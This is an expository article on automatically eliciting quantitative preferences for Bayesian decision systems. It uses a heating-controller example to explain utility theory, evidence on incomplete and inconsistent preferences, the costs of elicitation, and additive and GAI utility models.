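# Automatic elicitation of quantitative preferences for Bayesian decision making

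## What must a Bayesian decision system be told about preferences?

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants and recording it in a form that a decision procedure can use. The form depends on the procedure. A list of favourite dishes can be enough for a restaurant guide, but a Bayesian decision system chooses under uncertainty by weighting each possible result by its probability, so it needs numbers that convey more than a ranking. Traditionally, a trained analyst obtains these numbers through interviews. Researchers in artificial intelligence, operations research and control theory have looked for ways to automate this.

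### A heating controller

A controller might set the heating in a flat each evening for a householder who cares how warm the rooms are the next morning and how much energy the boiler burned overnight. *Automated Preference Elicitation for Decision Making* (Kárný, 2013) calls the householder the *participant*, meaning the person, device or group whose preferences the system serves. The heating setting is the *decision*, written d. Room temperature and energy use are *attributes*, the observable features of the result by which the participant judges it, and a stands for all of them together. The participant chooses the attributes. The controller may also log humidity and pump speed, but these are only data if the householder is indifferent to them.

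The boiler, the walls and the weather make up the environment. The controller cannot predict them exactly, so it uses an *environment model* M(a|d), the probability of each attribute value given a decision. A *strategy* S(d) is the controller's rule for picking a setting. The rule may be randomised, for example choosing economy with probability 0.9 and steady heating with probability 0.1. With two settings and invented probabilities, the environment model fits in a small table.

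| Setting | Comfortable, low use | Comfortable, high use | Cold, low use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Steady | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two householders can agree on every entry in this table and still need different settings, because they differ in how much they mind the cold compared with the bill. The environment model doesn't include these preferences, so the controller has to get them from somewhere else.

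### Why a ranking is not enough

An obvious approach is to ask the householder to rank the options. Decision theorists start from a *preference relation*, a set of comparisons of the form "B is at least as good as A". Someone who considers each of two options at least as good as the other is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the two standard conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the householder considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If the householder's preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, the options can be ranked from worst to best, possibly with ties.

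The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a householder likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, the householder will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending up with A again but less money.

Completeness is harder to defend. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains only the judgements a person makes and does not oblige anyone to have a view on every pair. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other conditions. A controller must pick some setting every evening, so its choices are complete even if the householder's preferences are not. Where there are gaps in those preferences, something other than the householder's judgement determines the setting.

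Suppose, though, that the householder ranks all three results in the table without hesitation: comfortable with low use is best, comfortable with high use is second, and cold with low use is worst. The controller still can't choose a setting from this ranking alone. Steady heating guarantees the middle result, while economy gives a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. If the worst result scores 0 and the best scores 1, any score in between fits the middle result equally well. Economy averages 0.7, so it is the better choice if the middle result scores 0.6, but steady heating is better if the middle result scores 0.9. Averages computed from the ranking alone are therefore arbitrary.

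The missing information is how far apart the results lie. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure this with a *lottery*, an option that yields each of several results with a stated probability. The householder compares getting the middle result for certain with a lottery between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best is varied until the two options seem equally good. If that happens at a 60% chance, the middle result gets utility 0.6. A householder who dreads a cold bedroom might hold out for 90%, which gives a utility of 0.9. These are the two numbers that led to different settings above. In this example, elicitation only has to establish whether the householder's point of indifference lies above or below 70%.

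A *utility function* u assigns such a number to every result. The *expected utility* of a decision is the average of those numbers, weighted by the environment model:

EU(d) = Σ M(a|d) · u(a), summed over all attribute values a.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified ranking uncertain prospects by this average with a theorem about preferences. They added two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, mixing each of them with the same third option, in the same proportion, preserves that order. For a finite set of results and all the lotteries over them, a participant's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks the lotteries as the participant does. Peterson's *Proof of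 the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* starts by picking out a best and a worst result, much as the heating example did.

The utility function is unique only up to scale and origin. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 10 turns a comparison of 0.7 with 0.6 into one of 17 with 16, which leaves the same option ahead. The system can therefore choose two of the utilities freely and has to find the rest. This freedom becomes a problem when the participant is a group. Two flatmates may both report indifference at 60%, even though the difference between the best and worst outcomes is a mild annoyance to one and misery to the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, their utility functions provide no way to compare those differences, so a controller that added the flatmates' utilities would be relying on a further assumption.

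Independence is the condition people are best known for violating. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, one ticket is drawn from 100. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer the resulting 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the first choice requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be larger than 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both. A system given such answers has to either treat one of them as a mistake or give up on expected utility for that participant.

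### Keeping belief apart from utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, whereas the 0.7 in the table for heating settings is somebody's judgement about the house and the night ahead. A second householder might reasonably put it at 0.5.

Leonard Savage dealt with this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by separating *outcomes*, which are what matters to a person, from *states*, which are features of the world that the person is unsure of and cannot control. An option is then a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. For example, economy assigns "comfortable, low use" to a mild night and "cold, low use" to a freezing one, while steady heating assigns "comfortable, high use" to both. Savage proved that if someone's preferences over a rich enough collection of such rules satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function over the states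 and a utility function over the outcomes, which is again unique up to scale and origin. The person ranks options by the expected utility these two functions give. *On rereading Savage* (2021) places this result between two earlier ones. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti took the value of money as given and derived personal probabilities from betting, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utility.

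Preferences can reveal beliefs. If the householder can choose between a prize if the night is mild and the same prize if it freezes, and chooses the first, they presumably think a mild night is more likely. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same in either weather, which Savage has to assume as an axiom. If a warm bedroom is worth more on a freezing night, the description of that outcome has to include the weather.

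Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued that the case for Savage's axioms relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so its defenders cannot dismiss the evidence that people violate the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the functions derived from a person's preferences need not match the person's actual beliefs and desires, although interpreting them as beliefs and desires may still be the best explanation of the preferences.

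The separation of probability from utility is useful to someone building a controller whether or not Savage's axioms hold. Savage started from preferences over options and derived probability and utility from them. The builder works in the opposite direction, supplying a probability model and a utility function and computing which option to prefer. The two inputs can then come from different sources. A year of temperature logs will improve the environment model a great deal, but nobody could work out from the logs alone whether the householder minds the bill.

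The system learns from the logs by Bayes' rule. It starts with a *prior distribution*, its probabilities for the unknown features of the environment before it sees the data. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the observed data under that possibility, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the *posterior distribution*, which becomes the prior for the next observation. Giocoli, in *From Wald to Savage*, describes the Bayesian agent of economics as one that maximises subjective expected utility and revises beliefs by Bayes' rule.

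When attributes and decisions take only a few values, Kárný shows that the rule, with a suitable prior, reduces to counting. The system keeps a table of how often each attribute value has followed each decision. It starts the table with imagined observations that express prior knowledge, and it estimates M(a|d) as the share of the counts in row d that belong to a. Say the controller begins with ten imagined economy nights, seven comfortable and three cold, which gives the 0.7 above. The house turns out to be draughty, and only three of the first ten real economy nights are comfortable. The counts are now ten comfortable and ten cold, so the estimate falls to 0.5. For the householder whose point of indifference was 60%, the better setting has changed from economy to steady heating, although their preferences have not changed. If the controller had begun with 100 imagined nights in the same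 proportion, the estimate would be 73 out of 110, about 0.66, and economy would still be the better setting.

Once the controller settles on steady heating, it counts no more economy nights, so a mistaken estimate for economy can last indefinitely. Kárný warns that always choosing the decision that currently looks best may stop learning altogether, which is one reason to allow randomised strategies.

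### What "automatic" means

A Bayesian decision system needs utilities, which an elicitation expert traditionally supplies by questioning the participant or people who know the field and turning their answers into numbers. In practice, Kárný observes, engineers more often choose a utility function in advance and tune its parameters by hand until the results look acceptable, which he calls laborious and unreliable. Automatic elicitation removes the need for both the expert and the manual tuning, but the participant still has to provide some information. In the simulated heating system in Siváková and Kárný's *Experiments with the User's Feedback in Preference Elicitation*, users name the states and actions they would like to see and then give the controller's performance a school mark from 1 to 5. An algorithm uses the marks to adjust two remaining parameters, and the users need no knowledge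 of decision theory.

Kárný sets three requirements for a system of this kind:

1. It uses a consistent and complete decision theory. "Complete" describes the theory here and is a separate matter from the completeness of anyone's preferences.
2. In modelling the environment, it makes full use of the participant's knowledge and of the data that arrive while the strategy is running.
3. It respects the participant's preferences, and it refines its description of them with information from the data.

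Savage's separation falls between the second requirement and the third. Bayes' rule is a well-established tool for the second. Kárný finds the serious gap in the third, and Kárný and Siváková, in *Agent's Feedback in Preference Elicitation*, likewise call putting wishes into numbers the harder problem. Part of the difficulty is size. Their simulated environment has fifteen states and seven actions, which makes 105 combinations. Even with the utilities of the best and worst combinations fixed, a utility function with no simplifying assumptions has 103 values left to find. Each is in principle a point of indifference that the participant would have to locate.

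Two main lines of work try to fill the gap. One keeps a probability distribution over the utility functions the participant might have and updates it each time the participant answers a question, as in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019). The other replaces the utility function with an *ideal distribution*, a joint probability distribution over attributes and decisions that gives high probability to wanted behaviour and low to unwanted behaviour. Kárný, Tatiana V. Guy and colleagues in Prague began the second line, and Kárný and Molnárová (2025) continue it in *Discounted fully probabilistic design of decision rules*.

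## Why is it hard to get this description from a participant?

Asking the householder for a point of indifference assumes that they have one and that a different question would have led to the same one. Experiments with gambles cast doubt on both assumptions. Observing how satisfied the householder is, instead of asking questions, creates other difficulties.

### Some comparisons have no answer

In 1962 Robert Aumann proposed a version of expected utility theory without completeness. Instead of one utility function, the householder has a set of them, U, and considers decision d at least as good as decision d′ only if

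Σ M(a|d) · u(a) ≥ Σ M(a|d′) · u(a) for every u in U.

When d has higher expected utility than the other option under some of these functions and lower under others, the householder cannot rank the two. Suppose their utility for a comfortable but expensive night could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. Economy still has an expected utility of 0.7, which is within that range, so they cannot rank it against steady heating. Truman Bewley attributed such gaps to beliefs instead. In his theory, the householder has one utility function but several environment models, and can rank two options only if the ranking is the same under every model.

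Being unable to say which setting is better is easily mistaken for indifference, but the two differ when one option improves slightly. If the settings are exactly equally good, a one-euro rebate on economy nights makes economy the better choice. A householder whose utility ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 still can't say which is better after a rebate that small.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) reports an experiment built on this difference. Subjects chose 21 times between two urns of 100 red and black balls and won €15 if the ball drawn was their colour. One urn had an unknown mix that never changed, while the other had a known mix that went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Subjects could also say they were indifferent and let chance pick the urn. Standard models with complete preferences predict that a subject will do this at most once,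 because five more balls of the right colour should make one urn the better choice. About half the subjects did it repeatedly. Hardly anyone did when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, so carelessness is a poor explanation.

Some people may like leaving a choice to chance, and *Ranges of Randomization* reports that this preference is widespread. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore ran a further experiment to distinguish it from incomplete preferences. About half of the people with the unusual pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they wanted to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. This supports a much weaker claim than the 2015 version of the paper, which attributed the whole pattern to incompleteness.

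In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) applied a stricter test. Their 218 subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, they stated what known chance of winning the same prize would be equally good, giving a range if they wished. They could also choose between the shapes at random. Someone with complete preferences may randomise to hedge, so Halevy and colleagues identified combinations of answers that even a very general model of hedging rules out. Subjects randomised in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of those rounds and hedging another 38%. The remaining 30% pointed to incomplete preferences. This is a lower bound, because people with incomplete preferences can also give answers that fit indifference or hedging.

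That experiment's results for squares and rectangles are particularly informative for a system with several attributes. Subjects were about equally good at spotting the larger of two squares (58% correct) and the larger of two rectangles (55%). Half of them rated each bet on the squares at exactly 50%, but only 18% did so for the rectangles, which differ in both length and width. For the rectangles, 54% gave a range for at least one bet. Weighing two dimensions seems to have made the comparison harder, although subjects did about as well at it.

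In all these experiments, the unknown quantity was a fact about urns or shapes. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, also looked for gaps in people's tastes. They had 639 people compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 if it was a verb and $9 if it wasn't, while another paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. Subjects could prefer either gamble, rank them the same, or say they didn't know. To reward honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used them to estimate each person's preferences, then paid the person according to what the estimate predicted for a new pair of gambles. They left the "don't know" answers out of the estimate.

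Of these subjects, 39% said "don't know" at least once, though they gave that answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. They seem to have meant it, because when they were given a gamble and an identical copy, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Subjects called gambles equal when the payoffs were close together and tended to say "don't know" when they were far apart. Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs from a separate group and wrote others as convoluted sums, and 76% of that group said "don't know" at least once. Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme does not guarantee honest answers and gives subjects no way to ask for a random pick. Nielsen and Rigotti did try two quite different estimation procedures, and the answers barely changed.

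Nielsen and Rigotti's most useful result for a controller is that most of the indecision was about taste for risk, so better knowledge of the environment would not have removed it. Among subjects who were sure of the chance of a verb, 36% still said "don't know" at least once, against 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new groups the exact probability, 37% still said it at least once.

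An obvious remedy is a "don't know" button. Nielsen and Rigotti gave the same people the same comparisons with and without one. Of the forced choices, 4.0% were intransitive, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences people gave when they could decline. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an alternative for choices without risk, in which subjects may select several items from a menu. The choices of nearly 60% of subjects fit well with stable preferences that allow for ties and for options the person can't compare. A system can record such incomparable options by storing an upper and a lower utility for each option, as in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025).

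People do not notice all the gaps in their preferences. In 14% of cases, Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects stated a strict preference in one format and chose the other gamble in the forced format. These switches were concentrated on the comparisons where other people said "don't know", with a correlation of about 0.8. If every switch counted as a hidden gap, 98% of subjects would have incomplete preferences, but Nielsen and Rigotti accept that some switches may be random. Logged behaviour is even harder to interpret. Cajueiro and Ribeiro show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that when the analyst cannot choose the menus, checking whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard and may even require infinite data. Even if the system records a gap correctly, it needs a rule for choosing a setting when the householder has no view.

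### The answer depends on the question

The method in the heating example fixes a sure result and varies the chance in a lottery to find a *probability equivalent*. The *certainty equivalent* method fixes the lottery and varies the sure result. For example, the system could offer the householder a 50% chance of €200 off the annual bill, and nothing otherwise, and ask what certain discount would be just as good. If they say €80, and the utilities of €0 and €200 are 0 and 1, then €80 has utility 0.5. A week later, the system could ask what chance of €200 would be as good as a certain €80. The answer should be 50%. If the householder says 60%, €80 has utility 0.6, and the two methods have given different utility functions for the same person.

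Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran this kind of check in four experiments, with gains and with losses. They asked each subject for either a certainty equivalent or a probability equivalent, and later for the matching equivalent of the other kind. Probability equivalents gave systematically higher utilities than certainty equivalents.

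The way people weigh probabilities cannot alone explain the mismatch. In *prospect theory*, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people act as if a 90% chance counted for less than 0.9 and a 1% chance for more than 0.01. Suppose the householder treats a chance p as a weight w(p), with larger chances getting larger weights. The first answer then means u(€80) = w(0.5), and the second means u(€80) = w(p), so the two agree only at p = 0.5, whatever the shape of w. Something else must change between the questions. The reference point is a plausible candidate, because when €80 is on offer for certain, ending up with nothing feels like losing €80, so people demand a better chance before they will gamble.

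Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 to correct the answers for both effects. For a probability equivalent p, their correction takes the sure result as the reference point and computes

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1−p)],

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses and λ says how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates put λ at 2.25. Take the householder who held out for a 90% chance of the best night. With the same estimates, w⁺(0.9) is about 0.71 and w⁻(0.1) about 0.17, so the corrected utility of the middle result is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.38), or 0.65 instead of 0.9. That is below 0.7, and the controller should switch from steady heating to economy. (The application to the heating example is an illustration, not part of the 2001 proposal.)

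So the correction can reverse a decision because of averages estimated from other people. Researchers also dispute the psychology behind it. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found that expected utility performed well when outcomes were far from certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of subjects. The data were strongly inconsistent with prospect theory's probability weighting, and a direct preference for certainty explained the results more simply.

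If the certain option causes the problem, the system can instead ask participants to compare two lotteries, as in *Lottery Equivalents*. The householder might compare a 50% chance of the middle result with a chance p of the best, with the worst result otherwise in both cases. If the householder is indifferent at p = 0.33, then 0.5 · u = 0.33, so u is 0.66. This method is less precise, because an error of 0.01 in p changes u by 0.02.

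Wakker and Daniel Deneffe's *trade-off method* of 1996 avoids having to know the probability weights at all. Let a coin toss decide the discount on the heating bill. One option pays €200 on heads and €100 on tails. The other pays €50 on tails, and the householder says how much it must pay on heads to be equally good, say €280. The question is then repeated with €280 in place of €200, and the answer is €380. If heads and tails carry weights h and t, the two answers mean

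h · [u(280) − u(200)] = t · [u(100) − u(50)]

h · [u(380) − u(280)] = t · [u(100) − u(50)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from €200 to €280 is worth as much as the step from €280 to €380. This holds even if the householder gives heads a weight of 0.4 or has no idea how likely it is. Setting u(200) = 0 and u(380) = 1 gives u(280) = 0.5, and further questions extend the scale. Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on money and on years of life. People were more averse to risk with years of life than with money, but the two utility curves had a similar shape, which suggests that the extra caution came from departures from expected utility.

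The trade-off method still has two weaknesses. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects every later step. *Lottery Equivalents* describes the same problem in the conventional methods, where chaining can even magnify a bias. The trade-off method also needs an attribute that can be adjusted in small steps, so it works for amounts in euros but not for categories such as "comfortable" and "cold".

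The most serious conflict arises when a participant's answers to two questions imply opposite preferences between the same options. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this in 1971, using pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. A typical pair offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 (otherwise a loss of $1) and an 11/36 chance of winning $16 (otherwise a loss of $1.50). Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 subjects did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

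Expected utility can't represent this *preference reversal*, because the choice implies that the safer bet has the higher expected utility and the prices imply that the riskier one does. David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would vanish with real money and a careful design. In 1979 they compared a group playing for real money with one that was not. People who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time without real money and 70% of the time with it. The opposite reversal was much rarer, at roughly one in eight or fewer, so random error can't account for the pattern.

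A system can avoid the contradiction by asking only for choices or only for prices, but then it can't detect that the other kind of question would have produced a different ranking. A common explanation for the different rankings is that people start from the dollar payoff when asked to name a dollar amount. That gives some reason to distrust prices, but it doesn't show that choices are free of similar influences.

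### Preferences formed while answering

Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, and that the form of the question affects what they construct. On this view, the householder who gave 50% one week and 60% the next constructed a number each time they were asked, rather than misreporting one they already had.

Bayesian elicitation normally assumes that the participant has a true utility function. It uses a *response model*, the assumed probability of each answer given that function, and treats inconsistent answers as noise. Suppose the system wants to know whether the middle result is worth more than 0.7. It starts at even odds and assumes that each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Every "yes" multiplies the odds by four, so ten in a row bring them to more than a million to one. But if all ten questions offer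 a sure result against a gamble, and that format pushes answers upwards, the ten answers are closer to one piece of evidence than ten. Another format might have led to equal confidence in the opposite conclusion. These numbers are invented, but in general, asking more questions of the same kind reduces the system's uncertainty without correcting for the influence of the format.

People do not seem to make up all their preferences on the spot. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects repeated 86% of their strict preferences in the forced format. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some subjects had to choose between headsets every time, while others could pay a little to postpone the decision. There are signs that the forced group learned their own preferences by introspection during the experiment, without new information about the headsets. A householder may know that they hate a freezing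 bedroom but still have to make up how many euros each extra degree is worth to them.

A more cautious system would ask in several formats, show the householder any conflict and let them resolve it. It could also include the effect of the format in its response model. But if the householder had no true utility function, neither step can recover one. When they settle on 55%, their answers are consistent, but there is no earlier value to check them against. The system's builder, who chooses the formats, then partly decides what the householder will end up wanting.

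### Answering takes effort

Kárný's work on automatic elicitation assumes what he calls an imperfect participant, who can give only limited thought to any single decision. The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much time a full description would require of a participant. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects took about 8.8 seconds to state a strict preference between two simple gambles. Five such comparisons, halving the range each time, locate a point of indifference to within about three percentage points. The simulated environment described earlier has 103 free utilities, so a full description would take 515 comparisons, or about 76 minutes without a break. Real questions would take longer. In Halevy and colleagues' experiment, the median response took 39 seconds for the two squares and 48 for the two rectangles.

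Kárný and Siváková note that people cope poorly with several attributes at once, contradict themselves and tend to save their effort for other parts of the task. Hiring an expert to ask the questions shifts some of this burden but does not remove it. Kárný points out that the opinions an expert collects are subjective and come in many forms, so processing them takes a lot of effort. Even if processing were effortless, the expert's time and attention would still limit the quality of the result. Automation can remove the expert's limits, but not those of the people who supply the opinions.

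Many researchers respond by weighing the effort each question demands against the value of the information it brings. This greatly reduces the number of questions, but the system must also elicit how the householder would trade a minute of attention against room temperature and heating bills. Kárný prefers to ask for much less, essentially the most desirable values of each attribute, and to let an algorithm work out the numbers. The householder then says little about results that fall short of those values, so the algorithm has to fill in the missing preferences.

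### Satisfaction is hard to measure

Bayes' rule works well for the environment model, but using it to learn preferences with almost no questions to the participant is hard because no instrument records utility the way a thermometer records temperature. Kárný says that the system would need some measurement of how satisfied the participant is, and that obtaining it often demands an extreme amount of thought from the participant. The system would also have to relate each measurement to the conditions that produced it. The householder may be annoyed in the morning because the room was cold, because the bill arrived, or because they slept badly for some unrelated reason.

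Kárný and Siváková try to keep the measurement easy for the user by using school marks from 1 to 5. Their simulations run for 500 steps, and the user can give a mark every ten steps. If the user doesn't give one, the system reuses the last mark. The system estimates the probability of the next mark from the current mark and the latest change to two parameters of the controller. Each parameter can go up by 0.1, down by 0.1 or stay the same, so there are nine possible changes.

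Five possible marks and nine possible changes make 45 situations, and the system has at most 50 marks to learn from, or about one per situation. The model also leaves out the weather and the current values of the parameters, so a bad mark after a storm counts against whatever change the controller had just made. Adding those conditions would make the model more realistic but leave even fewer marks per situation.

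Marks also give only an order, so the step from 1 to 2 need not matter as much as the step from 4 to 5. Kárný and Siváková avoid this problem by making the best mark the sole target. The procedure that tunes the controller also has settings of its own, such as how often to ask the user and how far to move a parameter. Tuning those by the user's satisfaction would take another procedure, whose settings would need tuning in turn, so they choose the remaining values by hand. They hope eventually to leave only settings that have little influence on the result and to tune those automatically.

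Even perfect marks would cover only what has already happened. Kárný observes that the data usually cover only part of the possible behaviour, so the system has to start with assumed preferences for the rest and refine them by experiment. If the controller has never let the bedroom fall to 12 degrees, the marks contain no information about how much the householder would mind. The controller can find out by letting the room get that cold one night or by going back to asking the householder.

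## What do independence assumptions save, and when do they fail?

Asking about every possible result becomes impractical with more than a few attributes. Five attributes with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations, and fixing the utilities of the best and worst leaves 99,998 to find. At the rates used earlier, five comparisons per utility and 8.8 seconds per comparison, the questions would take the householder more than 1,200 hours. If overall utility is a weighted sum of one function per attribute, only 44 numbers are needed: eight values between the best and worst levels of each attribute, plus four weights (the fifth follows because they sum to one). Finding those would take about half an hour. The whole saving depends on assuming that the householder's preferences fit this weighted sum, which may be wrong.

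### From independence to a formula

An attribute is *preferentially independent* of the others if, when outcomes are certain, the participant ranks its levels in the same order whatever levels the other attributes take. A householder who prefers a warmer room at every level of energy use meets this condition for temperature. Someone who wants red wine with meat and white with fish violates it for wine.

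*Utility independence* extends the condition to lotteries. Suppose that after a cheap night the householder would rather take an even chance of 14 or 20 degrees than have 17 for certain, but after an expensive night would rather have the 17. They prefer warmer rooms in both cases, so temperature is preferentially independent of energy use, but it isn't utility independent, because their attitude to risk changes with the bill.

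*Additive independence* is stricter still. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first presented in 1995) defines it through the probabilities of each attribute taken separately. If two lotteries give the same chance of every temperature and the same chance of every level of energy use, the householder must be indifferent between them, even if warm nights coincide with high energy use in only one of them.

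Each condition leads to a formula. Let uᵢ be a function for attribute i that runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and let kᵢ be the utility of having attribute i at its best and all the others at their worst. Additive independence holds exactly when

u(a) = Σ kᵢ · uᵢ(aᵢ), with the weights kᵢ summing to 1.

If every set of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* is the standard source for the multiplicative form,

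1 + K · u(a) = Π [1 + K · kᵢ · uᵢ(aᵢ)].

Setting every attribute to its best level gives 1 + K = Π (1 + K · kᵢ), which determines K from the weights. In Bacchus and Grove's example, a person assigns 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. Dividing by 5 gives weights of 0.4 for health and 0.2 for wealth. K is then 5, since (1 + 5 · 0.4)(1 + 5 · 0.2) = 6. A positive K means the attributes are worth more together than separately, and a negative K means one can partly replace another.

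If each single attribute is utility independent of the rest, but not every set of attributes is, the utility function is *multilinear*, with a separate constant for every combination of attributes that might interact. The table lists how many numbers each form needs for five attributes with ten levels each. These counts are calculated from the formulas, not taken from the papers. The chain of pairs is explained below.

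| Form | Condition on preferences | Numbers to find |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | None beyond expected utility | 99,998 |
| Chain of four overlapping pairs | Only neighbouring attributes interact | 368 |
| Multilinear | Each attribute is utility independent of the rest | 70 |
| Multiplicative | Every set of attributes is utility independent of the rest | 45 |
| Additive | Additive independence | 44 |

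The multiplicative form needs only one more number than the additive form. But K has the same sign for every pair, so the form can't describe a householder for whom two attributes reinforce each other while another two are substitutes.

### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

Suppose the householder cares about having a warm bathroom and hot water in the morning. Having both is worth 1, having neither is worth 0, and either one alone is worth only 0.3, because a shower needs both. To test for additive independence, the system can offer two lotteries:

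- an even chance of both or neither
- an even chance of a warm bathroom only or hot water only.

Both lotteries give a 50% chance of a warm bathroom and a 50% chance of hot water, so additive independence requires the householder to be indifferent between them. This householder's expected utility is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so additive independence does not hold.

If two attributes are utility independent of each other, this one comparison is enough to show whether their utility function is additive. The function has the form k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂. The first lottery always has an expected utility of 1/2 and the second has (k₁ + k₂)/2, so the participant is indifferent only if the weights sum to one, which makes the product term zero. Without utility independence, the system would have to repeat the test at other levels of the attributes.

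Suppose a small heat pump can't always heat both the water and the bathroom by seven. One setting heats the water first, which guarantees hot water but leaves the bathroom cold. The other heats both together, and has both ready on 45% of mornings and neither on the rest. An additive utility function that treats the two attributes alike has to give each a weight of 0.5.

| Setting | True expected utility | Additive expected utility |
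|---|---|---|
| Water first | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The controller with the additive function heats the water first, so the householder gets a hot shower in a freezing room every day. The additive function leads to the wrong setting only when the chance that both jobs finish is between 30% and 50%. Above that range, both functions favour heating the water and the room together, and below it, both favour heating the water first.

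Choices between guaranteed results would not have exposed the problem, because the additive function ranks both above either one, and either one above neither, as the householder does. The same can happen with larger multiplicative utility functions, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In the health and wealth example, 1 + 5u is 6 for both, 3 for health alone, 2 for wealth alone and 1 for neither, and log 6 = log 3 + log 2. A system could score health at log 3 and wealth at log 2, add the scores, and rank all four states correctly. If it then averaged those scores over lotteries as if they were utilities, it would wrongly conclude that the person doesn't care whether health and wealth occur together.

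### Additive functions from unlabelled answers

An *additive value function* is a sum that only has to rank outcomes known with certainty. Researchers are still extending the conditions under which a system can recover one. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) question two people at once and receive both answers without knowing who gave which. In their example, each person considers a €30,000 car with a 200 km range and states the price at which a car with a 400 km range would be equally good. The answers are €34,000 and €43,000, and averaging them would describe neither person's preferences.

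The next question brings another unlabelled pair, which could match the first pair in either order, so after n such steps there may be 2ⁿ ways of assigning the answers. Auriau and colleagues assume that each person's value for an attribute rises along straight segments and that the points where the segments meet are known. This leaves only a finite number of slopes to find. A question within one segment of each attribute reveals both people's rates of exchange, but not which rate belongs to whom. The procedure therefore calculates the same slope in two ways, for instance by trading an attribute against two different segments of another. Only the correct assignment gives consistent slopes for both people. Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of questions always identifies both people's value functions.

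Two flatmates who share a heating app could in principle get separate descriptions this way. But the proof requires answers without any error, and the experiments on inconsistent answers suggest people are unlikely to give them. It also assumes, without testing, that both people have additive value functions. Auriau and colleagues leave open the cases of more than two people and of curves with any rising shape. A heating controller would still have to ask each flatmate about lotteries to learn their attitude to risk.

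### Overlapping groups of attributes

Some preferences don't fit even the multilinear form. Gonzales and Perny (2005), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, describe a diner whose favourite meal is lamb with red wine. Three meals tie for second: lamb with white wine, vegetables with red and vegetables with white. Beef with red comes next, then beef with white. Since lamb and vegetables are equally good with white wine, a multilinear function has to give the two foods the same score. They would then be equally good with red wine too, but this diner prefers the lamb.

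*Generalised additive independence*, usually shortened to GAI, allows for this. Peter Fishburn introduced the idea in 1967, and Bacchus and Grove gave it its present name. The utility function is a sum over groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. If the diner's choice of starter and choice of wine each depend on the main course but not on each other, then

u(starter, main, wine) = u₁(starter, main) + u₂(main, wine).

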